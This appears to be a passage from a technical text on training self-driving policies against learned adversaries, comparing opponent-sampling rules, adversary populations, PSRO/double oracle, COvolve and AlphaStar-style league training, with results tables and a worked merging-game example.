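The simplest sampling rule always picks the latest opponent, which is plain alternation. Other rules draw uniformly from all or the recent part of the history. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes these rules with one number, $\delta$. In round $v$, the program draws uniformly from the opponents saved between rounds $\delta v$ and $v$, so $\delta = 1$ gives only the latest opponent and $\delta = 0$ gives the whole history. The survey equates $\delta = 0$ with fictitious self-play, but short training phases may not produce policies close enough to best responses for fictitious self-play's convergence guarantee to apply. For values in between, old opponents eventually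 drop out. An adversary saved in round 40 drops out after round 80 if $\delta = 0.5$, and after round 50 if $\delta = 0.8$.

Training episodes usually limit the number of stored opponents more than disk space does, since a thousand networks with 100,000 weights each take only about 400 megabytes. Removing the oldest opponent first leaves only recent ones, while removing one at random keeps a sample of the whole history. Removing opponents that the driver always beats is risky, since the driver may beat them only because it keeps practicing against them. It would be safer to take such an opponent out of training, test the driver against it occasionally, and put it back if the success rate drops.

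### How often an old attack comes back

Suppose each driving phase has 1,000 episodes and the program saves one adversary per round. The table gives the number of episodes in round 100 against adversaries of different ages, counting the current adversary as part of the history:

| Adversary from | Latest only | Last ten rounds | Latter half of history | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
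| Round 60 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Round 95 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Round 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 10 |

Uniform sampling over the whole history never drops an attack, but practice against each one becomes scarce. In round $n$, every opponent gets $1000/n$ episodes. By round $T$, the adversary from round $j$ has had

$$1000\left(\frac{1}{j} + \frac{1}{j+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{T}\right)$$

episodes in total. After 100 rounds this comes to 5,187 for the first adversary, 708 for the fiftieth and 10 for the newest. Adversaries from the first 50 rounds account for 84% of all the episodes.

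*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* points out this bias and tries to correct it by weighting each opponent by the inverse square of its age. In a large pool, the newest opponent then gets about 61% of episodes. Over a long run, every opponent appears in roughly the same number of episodes, but nearly all of them occur while that opponent is new.

The correction did not work well in tests on a ten-round version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player remembers the last three rounds. Training with the corrected weights cycled, as did training against the latest opponent. With uniform sampling over the whole history, each saved policy beat most of its predecessors. Policies trained on the latter half of the history tended to lose to opponents that had just dropped out of the window. These results suggest that how often a policy currently trains against an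 opponent matters more than how often it has done so in total. The published results come from one training run per rule, though the experimenters describe them as typical.

### The current adversary's share

The driving policy needs enough practice against a new attack to learn a defence, but too large a share for the current adversary can bring cycling back. In the merging game with waiting, waiting is the best choice only if front-gap attacks make up between 3/7 and 1/2 of episodes. Let $f$ be their share among the stored opponents. The driving policy meets them at the rate

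$$c + (1-c)f$$

when the current adversary closes the front gap, and $(1-c)f$ when it closes the rear gap. The two rates differ by exactly $c$. Both can lie between 3/7 and 1/2 only if $c$ is at most 1/14, or about 7%. With $c = 1/2$ and an evenly split pool, the rates are 75% and 25%, and the driving policy switches between merging behind and merging ahead as before.

Uniform sampling automatically lowers the current adversary's share of episodes, to 1/14 by round 14. The exact limit on that share depends on the made-up success rates, and the problem arises only when attacks call for opposite decisions. If one policy can defend against both a cut-in and a late brake, the current adversary can safely take half the episodes, provided the policy still gets enough practice against the old attacks.

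### From the hall of fame to simulated wrestling

The idea of replaying stored opponents comes from simulated evolution. *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution* (Rosin and Belew, 1997) introduced a "hall of fame" that saves good individuals from earlier generations, so that new players have to face them too. Rosin and Belew tested it on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe.

*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) brought stored opponents to deep reinforcement learning with simulated bodies, with both players learning at the same time. In a race between two four-legged "ants", training against the latest opponent let one ant become more skilled early in training, and the other never recovered. Training against randomly chosen older versions of the opponent was more stable.

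They then trained sumo wrestlers with four values of $\delta$ and matched them against one another at equal stages of training. The remaining games were draws.

| Training opponents drawn from | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest only ($\delta = 1$) | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Latest fifth ($\delta = 0.8$) | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Latest half ($\delta = 0.5$) | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
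| Whole history ($\delta = 0$) | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

The best rule for choosing stored opponents differed between the ant and the humanoid. For the humanoid, training against opponents from the whole history was hardly better than training against the latest one alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained humanoid is useless as a training partner because it falls over within a few steps, while even an ant that moves at random is a decent opponent in a small ring. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, dropping the older half of the stored opponents did harm, because a policy that plays rock is a useful opponent however old it is.

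Adversarial traffic probably has opponents of both sorts. An untrained adversary that wanders off the road teaches the driver nothing, so it makes sense to start saving opponents only once the adversary can cause failures. A simple early attack such as hard braking stays dangerous even after later adversaries become more skilled.

Results from other games are mixed. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) reports that in the board game Gomoku, agents trained against random past opponents won about 54% of games against agents trained against the latest one. In a wrestling simulation, the two kinds of agent did equally well.

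### The wind-farm comparison

*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* compares three training schemes. In the "arms race" described earlier, each controller trains against only the latest sensor-falsifying adversary. In the second scheme, each controller trains against a "zoo" of all earlier adversaries plus ordinary random errors, sampled uniformly at the start of every episode. In the third, the controller and adversary learn at the same time.

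The zoo's controllers produced the most power at nearly every iteration, both with accurate sensors and with random errors. After iteration 8, though, they lost the ability to work with accurate sensors. This may be because they weren't trained on them, as the paper does not list accurate sensors among the zoo's training conditions. A pool of opponents for driving should therefore always include ordinary traffic.

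The arms race produced a more robust controller than the zoo did. The experimenters tested the best controller from each of the three schemes against the strongest adversaries from all three. The arms-race controller kept its 7.9% gain in its worst matchup, while the paper gives worst-case losses of 32% and 39% for the other two.

Dilution could be part of the explanation. By the ninth iteration, the zoo held about ten opponents, so each got roughly 25,000 of that iteration's 250,000 steps. The zoo's later adversaries had also become weaker, as they had in the arms race. But training runs varied so much that the result could also be luck. The concurrent scheme, in which the adversary came to dominate, differed from the others in more than its choice of opponents, because it also used one simulator at a time instead of six and updated less often.

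The lessons about dilution and keeping ordinary conditions in the pool probably apply to driving too, but the ranking of the three schemes may not. A falsified reading hides the true state from the controller, whereas a driver can usually see a car that cuts in.

### The drone comparison

The drone study by Tang and colleagues is closer to traffic because the learned opponent steers a vehicle and reacts to the other side. In a simulated room six metres wide, they compared training both sides simultaneously against the latest opponent, sampling uniformly from stored opponents, and favouring stored opponents that the learner often fails against.

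Both stored-opponent schemes added one pursuer and one evader to their pools whenever the training curves levelled off, and neither removed any. Every policy got 30,000 updates, or about 3.9 billion transitions. The table shows the share of time the evader was in view, averaged over two training runs. Higher figures favour the pursuer.

| Training opponents | Learned pursuer, scripted evader | Scripted pursuer, learned evader | Learned pursuer, evaders trained by uniform sampling |
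|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 84.9% | 12.3% | 68.2% |
| Stored, uniform | 83.0% | 6.1% | 70.2% |
| Stored, favouring failures | 86.9% | 5.3% | 77.3% |

Replaying stored opponents most clearly helped evaders facing the scripted pursuer. Under simultaneous training, their time in view fell from 9.5% at the start to 4.0% after 2,000 updates, then rose to 12.3% by the end. They finished worse against this simple opponent than before simultaneous training began, which looks like forgetting. Evaders trained on stored opponents finished with about half as much time in view. The differences between pursuers are small compared with the variation between runs.

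Even so, training against the latest opponent gave the best average in both roles when Tang and colleagues weighted the three groups of learned opponents equally. This average somewhat overstates how well the pursuers did. They led only against evaders trained by the same method, and half of those pairings matched a pursuer with the evader it had just trained against. The same overlap should have hurt the evaders, but they still had the best average, so the method seems to have had a real advantage for them.

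Stored opponents also require more simulation than having both sides learn at once, because an episode against a frozen opponent trains only one policy instead of two. Tang and colleagues therefore ran twice as many arenas for the stored-opponent schemes to give each policy the same amount of data. Strict alternation already freezes one side, so switching to a pool does not cause this increase.

The room had no obstacles or other traffic, and the evader's moves did not have to be survivable or realistic. Each method was run only twice, so the ranking is weak evidence of how the methods would compare in driving, but the evaders' decline is a good reason to test driving policies against simple old attacks.

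### Earlier checkpoints in self-play driving

In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested stored opponents in driving, though not against adversaries. They started with a policy trained for 100 billion transitions of self-play, in which copies of the policy drove the vehicles, each trying to reach its own destination. They then trained it for another billion transitions in several ways. One baseline continued self-play, and another let earlier checkpoints drive some of the vehicles.

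The test used 1,000 highly interactive scenes and 1,000 random ones, each with eight kinds of traffic. A run scores zero if the car misses its goal, causes a collision or leaves the road. Otherwise the score depends on comfort and lane keeping. The table gives averages out of 100, with the standard deviation across three training runs:

| Training | Interactive scenes | Random scenes |
|---|---|---|
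| Starting policy | 58.53 | 66.80 |
| Continued self-play | 58.69 ± 0.06 | 68.20 ± 0.13 |
| Self-play with earlier checkpoints | 58.68 ± 0.38 | 68.34 ± 0.13 |

The earlier checkpoints made no measurable difference. There was little forgetting to prevent, since the policy trained with continued self-play still completed 96.3% of the interactive tests that the starting policy had completed, and 99.2% of the random ones. The starting policy's main weakness was hesitation, as it ran out of time in 23.1% of interactive tests and caused a collision in only 3.8%. Replaying older copies of the same hesitant policy is unlikely to fix this.

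This null result is therefore weak evidence about adversarial traffic, where the current adversary can stop using an attack that the driver still needs to practise against. It suggests, though, that mixing in old checkpoints won't improve a driving policy that has no forgetting problem.

### Weak, repeated and related opponents

Training against old opponents can waste time. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) trained players of a card game against either their current policy or earlier checkpoints. Players trained against their current policy scored higher in all three tests, by 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points with PPO and by 3.7 to 6.1 with another algorithm. The paper attributes this to old checkpoints, which use part of the training budget on "stale mistakes" that the learner can already beat.

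Repeated attacks are another problem. If an adversary brakes late for 19 rounds and cuts in for one, uniform sampling gives the cut-in only 5% of episodes, however dangerous it is. Engineers can find the duplicates in a cross-play matrix, because adversaries that use the same attack should have nearly identical columns. They could then keep one or two copies of each attack.

A more serious problem is that all the opponents in a pool usually descend from the same starting network. If none of them ever found a certain attack, a policy cannot learn to defend against it by training on the pool. This gap can be large. Gleave and colleagues trained a new blocker that defeated a runner from the experiments of Bansal and colleagues, even though that runner had trained against stored opponents.

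Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, measured the effect of adding more lineages. They evolved wheeled predator robots that chase prey robots, with ten runs per method and 75 billion simulation steps per run. A predator scores the fraction of the episode left when it catches the prey, and the prey scores the fraction it survives. The table gives the average scores of the best robots from each method against the best opponents from all the methods:

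| Method | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| Hall of fame, one lineage | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Hall of fame limited to 25,000 opponents | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Hall of fame shared by ten lineages | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| No stored opponents, 80 robots per side | 0.572 | 0.720 |

The size-limited version removed a robot if another stored robot did at least as well against opponents from every period. It was not significantly better than the plain hall of fame. Sharing the archive among ten lineages did help significantly, even though the lineages split the same total budget. With the plain hall of fame, the final robots did steadily better against older opponents only within about the most recent 40% of the run, although the program drew opponents uniformly from the whole history.

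The best method kept no archive. It regularly tested changed robots against opponents they had not just trained with, and let them replace existing robots only if they did better in those tests. Engineers who train driving policies could do the same and still keep their pool of stored adversaries. They could hold some of the adversaries out of training and use them to decide which driving policy to keep.

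## Adversary populations and equilibrium mixtures

Engineers can train several adversaries in parallel and pair the driving policy with a random one in each episode, which avoids relying on a single lineage of adversaries. Another method adds policies to the population one at a time, training each against a mixture of existing opponents computed from the results so far.

### Adversaries that learn side by side

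Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, tried the first approach on simulated robots. Their method, RAP, works as follows:

1. Give one agent and $n$ adversaries random starting weights.
2. At the start of each episode, pick one adversary, each with equal probability. Run the whole episode with that adversary, which receives the negative of the agent's reward.
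3. After a batch of episodes, update the agent on all of them and each adversary on the episodes it took part in. Return to step 2.

RAP updates all the learners together, so it is not strict alternation. The adversary perturbs the agent's action by up to a quarter of the agent's own maximum.

A population should make the agent's learning problem change more gradually, because when one of three adversaries switches to a new attack, only about a third of the episodes change. A population can also represent uncertainty that a single adversary with a Gaussian policy cannot. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a robot walking east in a strong wind that may blow from the north or the south, where two adversaries are enough.

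They trained a hopper, a running "half-cheetah" and a four-legged ant, with ten runs per setting and the same total number of steps in each. They tested the agents without an adversary, changing the friction of individual body parts instead. The last column shows agents trained with random mass and friction.

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
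| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training against three adversaries worked better than training against one on every robot, but the margin was large only for the hopper, and on the ant five adversaries did no better than one. In a further test with up to eleven adversaries, the hopper's score rose as the number increased to three and then generally declined. Each adversary in a larger population gets fewer episodes, and Vinitsky and colleagues suspect, but did not confirm, that the agent learns to exploit half-trained opponents.

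### The swap test

Scores under altered friction are a poor measure of exploitability, so Vinitsky and colleagues tested the agent from each training run against the adversaries from every other run. This gives a cross-play matrix indexed by training run instead of by round. Agents trained against one adversary scored well against it but far worse against the adversary from any other run, while agents trained against three adversaries did well in almost every pairing.

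The swap test takes little extra work, since researchers usually have several training runs anyway. It is also lenient, because the swapped adversaries never trained against the agent they attack, and each score in the three-adversary matrix is an average over three opponents, which could hide one that beats the agent. Adversaries in a population might also be weaker. Vinitsky and colleagues raise this possibility, and cite the better scores under altered physics as evidence of real robustness.

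*ARC* (2021) provides the most direct evidence that adversary populations help in driving. It starts with a policy that imitates ordinary driving and fine-tunes it in several simulators at once, each with its own adversary. For a harder test, it then freezes the policy and trains five new adversaries against it. A policy fine-tuned against one adversary overfitted badly and did poorly both in ordinary driving and against the new adversaries. A policy fine-tuned against several adversaries resisted the new ones better than the original imitation policy did and drove about as well in ordinary conditions.

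A policy could also try to identify its opponent. RAP's agents can't do this because they have no memory, and Vinitsky and colleagues leave the idea to future work. In car racing, *FormulaZero* (2020) generates a population of opponents in advance, updates its estimate of the current opponent during the race, and chooses plans that still work if that estimate is somewhat wrong. The method also worked on small physical racecars.

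### Why independent adversaries may find the same attack

RAP relies on random starting weights and noisy gradients to make its adversaries differ. Nothing in its objective rewards them for doing so. For a fixed driving policy $\mu$,

$$\min_{\nu_1,\dots,\nu_n}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\mu,\nu_i) = \min_{\nu} J(\mu,\nu),$$

because each adversary does best by using the most harmful attack, whatever the others do. With perfect learning, a population would therefore be no better than a single adversary. Any benefit must come from imperfect learning, for example when adversaries get stuck on different attacks or change attacks at different times. Vinitsky and colleagues say they have no compelling theoretical explanation, and ask whether one adversary with a random number among its inputs would do as well.

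In the merging game, closing the front gap is the best attack for every adversary whenever the driving policy merges ahead more than 4/11 of the time. Three adversaries that learn equally fast would all close the front gap, then all switch to the rear gap once the policy starts merging behind, so the population would cycle exactly as one adversary does. If they learn at different speeds, the policy trains against some of each attack, which it needs to learn to wait.

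Engineers can make adversaries differ by giving them different rewards. *AED* (2025) uses a language model to write three reward functions, aimed at failures on the left, right and rear. On a simulated highway and roundabout, three training runs with these rewards found all or nearly all of the three failure types. Repeated runs with a single hand-written reward typically found one or two.

A reward can also exclude attacks by accident. In *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward* (2021), Liu, Mu and colleagues wanted to find crashes that were the driving policy's fault. Their attackers receive 10 for a crash and lose 10.5 for changing lanes or accelerating too hard. An attacker that causes a crash by cutting in therefore loses more than it gains, ignoring a small distance reward used to speed up training. The crashes they found look like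 the driving policy's mistakes, but a policy trained against such attackers would get little practice with cut-ins.

The same study shows why several attackers in one scene cannot replace a population. Adding a second attacker to a merging scene raised the attack success rate against one planner from 20% to 77%. The second attacker makes each episode harder, but the pair may still use the same joint attack every time.

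Another option is to give policies a bonus for differing from the rest of the population. *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), distinguishes two kinds of difference. *Behavioural diversity* compares the situations that policies reach and the actions they take there. *Response diversity* compares their results against the stored opponents, which for an adversary are the columns of the cross-play matrix. An adversary that closes the front gap half a second later than another behaves differently, but if each stored driver does equally well against both, it adds no response diversity.

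Neither kind guarantees a useful attack. An attack that every driver handles easily produces a new column but gives the drivers nothing to learn. Bighashdel and colleagues cite a related criticism from 2023 that measures of how widely a population's results spread do not track how close the population is to equilibrium.

### VCAT's curious attacker

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *VCAT*, address the same problem within a single attacker. They argue that attackers in existing methods keep exploiting weaknesses they already know, so the driving policy improves little. In their simulations, an attacking car meets the driving policy's car at a junction. Crashes are rare for an untrained attacker, so a reward that depends on them gives it little to learn from.

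VCAT adds two components. The first is a network that estimates the driving policy's future return in each state, which shows the attacker where the driver is in trouble before any crash happens. The second is a curiosity bonus based on *random network distillation*, in which one network learns to predict the output of another whose random weights are fixed. It trains on the states the attacker visits, so its prediction error is low in familiar states and high in new ones. VCAT computes this error from the internal features of the return-estimating network, so a state counts as new if it is new in ways that matter to the driver. The attacker's update weights the curiosity term at 0.2.

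The table shows how often each attacker caused a crash against the frozen driving policy:

| Attacker | Crossing without signals | Right turn at signals | Left turn at signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting position | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| PPO | 21.6% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| PPO with return estimate | 22.2% | 7.2% | 3.5% |
| PPO with return estimate and curiosity | 83.4% | 23.8% | 46.0% |

Curiosity accounts for nearly all of the gain. The return estimate alone hardly helped, although the experiment doesn't show whether curiosity would work as well without it.

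Cai and colleagues then froze the attacker and trained the driving policy against it. The retrained policy crashed in 3.0%, 10.8% and 6.3% of episodes against an attacker trained with a different algorithm, TD3. In the right-turn scene, the TD3 attacker had been slightly more successful than VCAT's against the original policy, so the drop to 10.8% is a real improvement. A policy trained against randomly placed cars crashed in 83.6%, 23.2% and 42.9% of episodes against VCAT's attacker, nearly the same rates as the original policy.

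The VCAT paper does not report training a new curious attacker against the improved driver, so the driver's exploitability is unknown. VCAT has only one attack phase and one defence phase. Curiosity makes the attacker try many things while it learns, but the driver trains only against the finished attacker, which may have settled on one attack. To expose the driver to more variety, engineers could save copies of the attacker at several points during its training and train the driver against all of them. They could also train several attackers with a shared novelty network, so that once one attacker has explored a state, the others stop earning a bonus for reaching it.

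### Growing a population with double oracle

RAP fixes the size of the population and samples from it uniformly. The *double oracle* method, which McMahan and colleagues proposed in 2003 for robust planning, instead starts small and computes both who should join and how often to use each member. An *oracle* here is any procedure that returns a best response. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exact oracle with deep reinforcement learning and called the result Policy-Space Response Oracles, or PSRO. For a driving policy and an adversary, it runs like this:

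1. Start with one or more policies on each side. Play every driving policy against every adversary and enter the average results in a payoff matrix $M$.
2. Solve the matrix for a meta-strategy on each side, which is a probability for each stored policy.
3. Train a new driving policy. In each episode its opponent is a frozen adversary drawn from the adversary's meta-strategy. Train a new adversary against the driving side's meta-strategy in the same way.
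4. Add both to the population, play the missing pairings and return to step 2. Stop when neither newcomer does better than the current equilibrium.

In the double oracle version, the meta-strategy is an equilibrium of the matrix. If $p_i$ is the probability of driving policy $i$, the program looks for the probabilities that make $v$ as large as possible subject to

$$\sum_i p_i M_{ij} \ge v \quad \text{for every stored adversary } j.$$

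This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even for large matrices.

Lanctot and colleagues show that other choices of meta-strategy reproduce older methods. Putting all the weight on the latest opponent gives alternating best responses, and weighting every past best response equally gives fictitious play.

### Double oracle in the merging game

In the version of the game where the driver can also wait, the driving side starts with merging ahead and the adversary starts with closing the front gap.

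| Step | Driving policies | Gaps closed | Driver's equilibrium mixture | Value in the matrix | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ahead | front | ahead | 0.20 | merge behind |
| 2 | ahead, behind | front | behind | 0.80 | close the rear gap |
| 3 | ahead, behind | front, rear | ahead 4/11, behind 7/11 | 0.58 | wait |
| 4 | ahead, behind, wait | front, rear | wait | 0.60 | none |

In step 3, the adversary's equilibrium mixture closes the front gap 5/11 of the time. Waiting scores 0.60 against that mixture and each merge scores 0.58, so the method adds waiting to the population. In step 4, neither side can improve, and the method stops at the exact equilibrium. Plain alternation never finds this equilibrium, and fictitious play only approaches it.

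The value in the matrix is a guarantee only once the method stops. In step 2 it is 0.80 only because the method has not yet found the rear-gap attack, and the true worst case is 0.40.

Progress is also not always steady. Suppose the driver starts by waiting, which is already optimal, while the adversary closes the front gap. The best response to that attack is to merge behind, so the next equilibrium of the matrix puts all the weight on that option, and the driver's guarantee falls from 60% to 40%. It recovers once the adversary adds the rear-gap attack. Bighashdel and colleagues note that in the worst case exploitability can keep rising until the last step.

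A variant called anytime PSRO avoids this by choosing the mixture with the best worst-case result against any adversary, stored or not. In the example, it would keep waiting. Engineers can't compute that mixture exactly in a driving simulator, but they can approximate it by adjusting its weights while training an adversary against it. A simpler precaution is to keep the earlier mixtures and test them all against newly trained adversaries before choosing one.

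### What the guarantee assumes

In a game with finitely many policies, the method must eventually stop, because every step before the last adds at least one new policy. When it stops, neither side can do better by switching to any other policy in the full game, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview, PSRO converges if it solves each matrix exactly and finds exact best responses. Bighashdel and colleagues give a weaker condition, that training has some chance of finding an improvement whenever one exists. Neither condition limits how long convergence takes. In rock-paper-scissors the population needs all three options, and some games with hidden information take exponentially many steps. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) reports that double oracle nevertheless stops early in many games.

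In driving, the number of possible policies is practically unlimited, and reinforcement learning can fail to find a better adversary even when one exists. When the search fails, engineers have shown only that their training budget was too small to improve on the mixture. The survey calls this a "resource-bounded" equilibrium.

Double oracle can stop even when rewards are not zero-sum. In Shapley's game, where fictitious play cycles forever, double oracle reaches the equilibrium after adding the four strategies missing from its initial sets. But a general-sum matrix game is much harder to solve than a zero-sum one, and its equilibrium may not maximize the driving policy's worst-case reward.

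An equilibrium mixture will also usually give no weight to ordinary traffic, which is rarely the most harmful opponent, or to old attacks that current driving policies handle well. A new driving policy trained from scratch against the mixture would then never meet either. Lanctot and colleagues guard against overfitting to a narrow set of opponents by giving every stored policy a minimum probability. In the poker game Leduc hold'em, exploitability was lowest when they spread 40% of the weight evenly across the stored policies. In driving, ordinary traffic would need a minimum share too.

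### The cost of the matrix

With $k$ policies on each side, the matrix has $k^2$ cells, and adding the $k$-th pair of policies creates $2k-1$ of them. Suppose each cell takes 400 episodes to estimate and each best response takes 10,000 to train. The fifth pair then requires 3,600 episodes of testing and 20,000 of training. From the 26th pair on, testing takes more episodes than training. A full matrix for 100 policies per side takes four million episodes. The number of episodes is far larger with more than two players, because $n$ players with $k$ policies each need $k^n$ cells.

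Running fewer episodes per cell would save time but make the mixture less reliable. If every cell is within $\epsilon$ of its true value, the mixture's true worst case against the stored adversaries is within $2\epsilon$ of the best possible. At 400 episodes, a success rate near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.025. This error is larger than the lead that waiting has in step 3 of the merging game, so a program with this much noise could easily stop at that step.

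Some versions compute only the parts of the matrix they need. A uniform meta-strategy requires no matrix. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) computes its mixtures without filling in the complete matrix, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) tries to remove the simulations.

In driving, training probably takes most of the time when populations are small. A policy that starts from scratch has to relearn steering and lane keeping before it can respond to any attack. Starting each new policy from an existing one saves that time, but brings back the problem of a population descended from one ancestor. To shorten training, Lanctot and colleagues fix the number of policies in advance and train them all in parallel, each against the policies at its own level and below. This only approximates PSRO, because every process works with slightly outdated copies of the other policies.

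In Lanctot and colleagues' Leduc hold'em experiments, PSRO and its parallel version reduced exploitability faster than neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) early in training, but NFSP ended with lower exploitability. PSRO did better than NFSP against fixed, weaker opponents. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that NFSP learns a more accurate mixture for situations late in a hand, while PSRO mixes whole policies only at the start of the hand.

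Researchers have also applied PSRO to related problems. *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023) uses it to train agents against a learned adversary that disturbs them. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) applies it to a vehicle-routing system in which an attacker falsifies data and a defender tries to detect the falsified data. Neither paper involves traffic that tries to make a driving policy crash.

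### COvolve

*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to driving by having a language model, GPT-5.2, write both sides as Python programs. One program is the driving policy, and the other is a whole environment that sets the traffic density, the pedestrians and how the other vehicles behave. In the driving experiments, which use the CARLA simulator, the car must complete a loop through a town without a collision, a red-light violation or a timeout.

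Each iteration has four steps:

1. The model writes several modified versions of an earlier driving policy. COvolve keeps the one that does best in the newest environment.
2. It runs every stored policy in every stored environment for 100 episodes and enters the success rates in a matrix.
3. It solves the matrix for the mixture of driving policies with the best worst case.
4. The model writes several modified environments. COvolve keeps the one in which that mixture does worst.

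Over time the environments came to include heavier traffic, more pedestrians, cars that brake abruptly and parked cars that narrow the lane. Built-in checks and restrictions on the generated code are meant to keep every environment solvable.

In COvolve, the environment side responds to a mixture, but each new driving policy is selected using only the newest environment, which is a big departure from PSRO. In the merging game, this rule would never produce a driver that waits, so the final mixture would guarantee 58% instead of 60%. The limitation may matter less in CARLA, because one environment can contain several random attacks and so act as a mixture.

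Sygkounas and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the driver: the latest policy, a uniform mixture of all the policies so far, and the equilibrium mixture. When tested on the environments generated during training, the latest policy had lost some of its ability to handle the earlier environments, while the equilibrium mixture kept more of it. This is partly expected, because COvolve chooses the mixture's weights to maximise its worst-case performance over those environments.

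A fairer test uses a CARLA town excluded from training. The latest policy succeeded in 62% of episodes there, the uniform mixture in 13% and the equilibrium mixture in 71%. These are averages over two training runs, with standard deviations of 9, 6 and 5 percentage points. The uniform mixture is clearly worst, but the equilibrium mixture's nine-point lead over the latest policy could be chance.

In the maze tasks, an agent navigates rooms and locked doors. On three standard mazes not used in training, the latest policy and the equilibrium mixture both succeeded in every episode, while the uniform mixture succeeded in 86%, 62% and 66% of episodes. These results are therefore no evidence that an equilibrium mixture beats the latest policy. In the main run, the latest maze policy also had the best average performance across all the generated mazes, so there was little forgetting for a mixture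 to correct.

The poor results for uniform mixtures are not evidence against RAP or uniform opponent pools. Those methods sample opponents uniformly during training, where a weak opponent wastes an episode. COvolve's uniform baseline instead samples drivers uniformly at test time, so some tests use an incompetent early driver.

COvolve's worst-case guarantee covers only the environments it has found, and only up to the error in the matrix. Its last step produces an environment chosen to defeat the final mixture, but no driver trains in it. The mixture's success rate in that environment would be a useful estimate of how exploitable the mixture still is, although a language model making small edits may miss much worse environments.

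### Putting a mixture on the road

The equilibrium guarantee applies to the mixture as a whole, so the car would have to store every policy with positive weight and sample one per episode, as COvolve does in simulation. It is unclear what counts as an episode on a real road. If the car samples once per trip, other drivers can see how it handles the first merge and predict how it will handle the second. If it samples more often, it could switch policies halfway through a manoeuvre.

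The guarantee also holds only on average over the policies drawn from the mixture. Without the option to wait, even the equilibrium driver in the merging game sometimes merges ahead into a closed front gap, where it usually fails. An engineer would want every policy in the mixture to be safe enough by itself.

Using only the newest policy would be simpler but can weaken performance. Lanctot and colleagues measured this loss in laser tag, a game in which two agents score by hitting each other with light beams. In an early form of the swap test, they paired players from separate training runs and measured how much their combined score fell.

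| Map | Independent learners | Parallel PSRO, full mixture | Parallel PSRO, top policy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small 2 | 34.2% | 5.5% | 14.7% |
| Small 3 | 62.5% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Small 4 | 71.7% | 15.0% | 11.8% |

The combined score fell more with the top policy than with the mixture on two maps and slightly less on the third. On all three maps, it fell far less with the top policy than with players trained only against each other. Much of the benefit therefore came from training against a population, and a single policy can retain this part of the benefit. However, laser tag is not zero-sum by this measure, and a fall in the combined score is not the same as exploitability.

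Engineers could instead choose the single driving policy with the best worst case in the matrix. This works well in the merging game only if the population includes waiting.

The remaining option is to distil the mixture into one network by training it to imitate the stored policies. A single Gaussian output would again blend the policies together, but the network can imitate each one separately if it also receives the index of the drawn policy as an input. NeuPL, a PSRO variant that Bighashdel and colleagues describe, represents its whole population in one shared network, which also lets new policies reuse skills that earlier ones learned.

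## League training

PSRO trains every new policy to respond as well as it can to the current mixture of opponents. League training gives agents different objectives. Some learn to do well against all opponents, while others, called *exploiters*, learn only to expose weaknesses and may play poorly in other respects.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) used a league to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. In the game, two players gather resources, build armies and fight on a map that neither can see in full. Many strategies form cycles in which each beats the next. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players. DeepMind (2019), which built AlphaStar, compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws instead of trying to beat every possible opponent.

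### AlphaStar's three roles

Every agent starts as a network that imitates human games and periodically adds a frozen checkpoint of itself to a shared opponent pool. *Main agents* are the ones intended for use after training. *Main exploiters* attack the current main agents, and *league exploiters* look for weaknesses that the whole pool shares. StarCraft players choose one of three races with different units, so the league trains one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race. These 12 learners produced almost 900 checkpoints in 44 days.

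| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 35% current main agents, 50% the whole pool, 15% old main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Current main agents, or their checkpoints while it wins less than 20% of games | The whole pool |
| Saves a checkpoint | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating everyone in the pool in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
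| Returns to the human-imitating network | Never | After every save | After a save, with probability 25% |

A main exploiter resets after every save, so it starts its next search from ordinary play instead of refining its last attack. Main agents never reset, because they have to accumulate defences. The 15% share directly addresses forgetting by bringing back opponents that a main agent has stopped beating. If there are no such opponents, those games go to the current main agents.

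### Prioritised fictitious self-play

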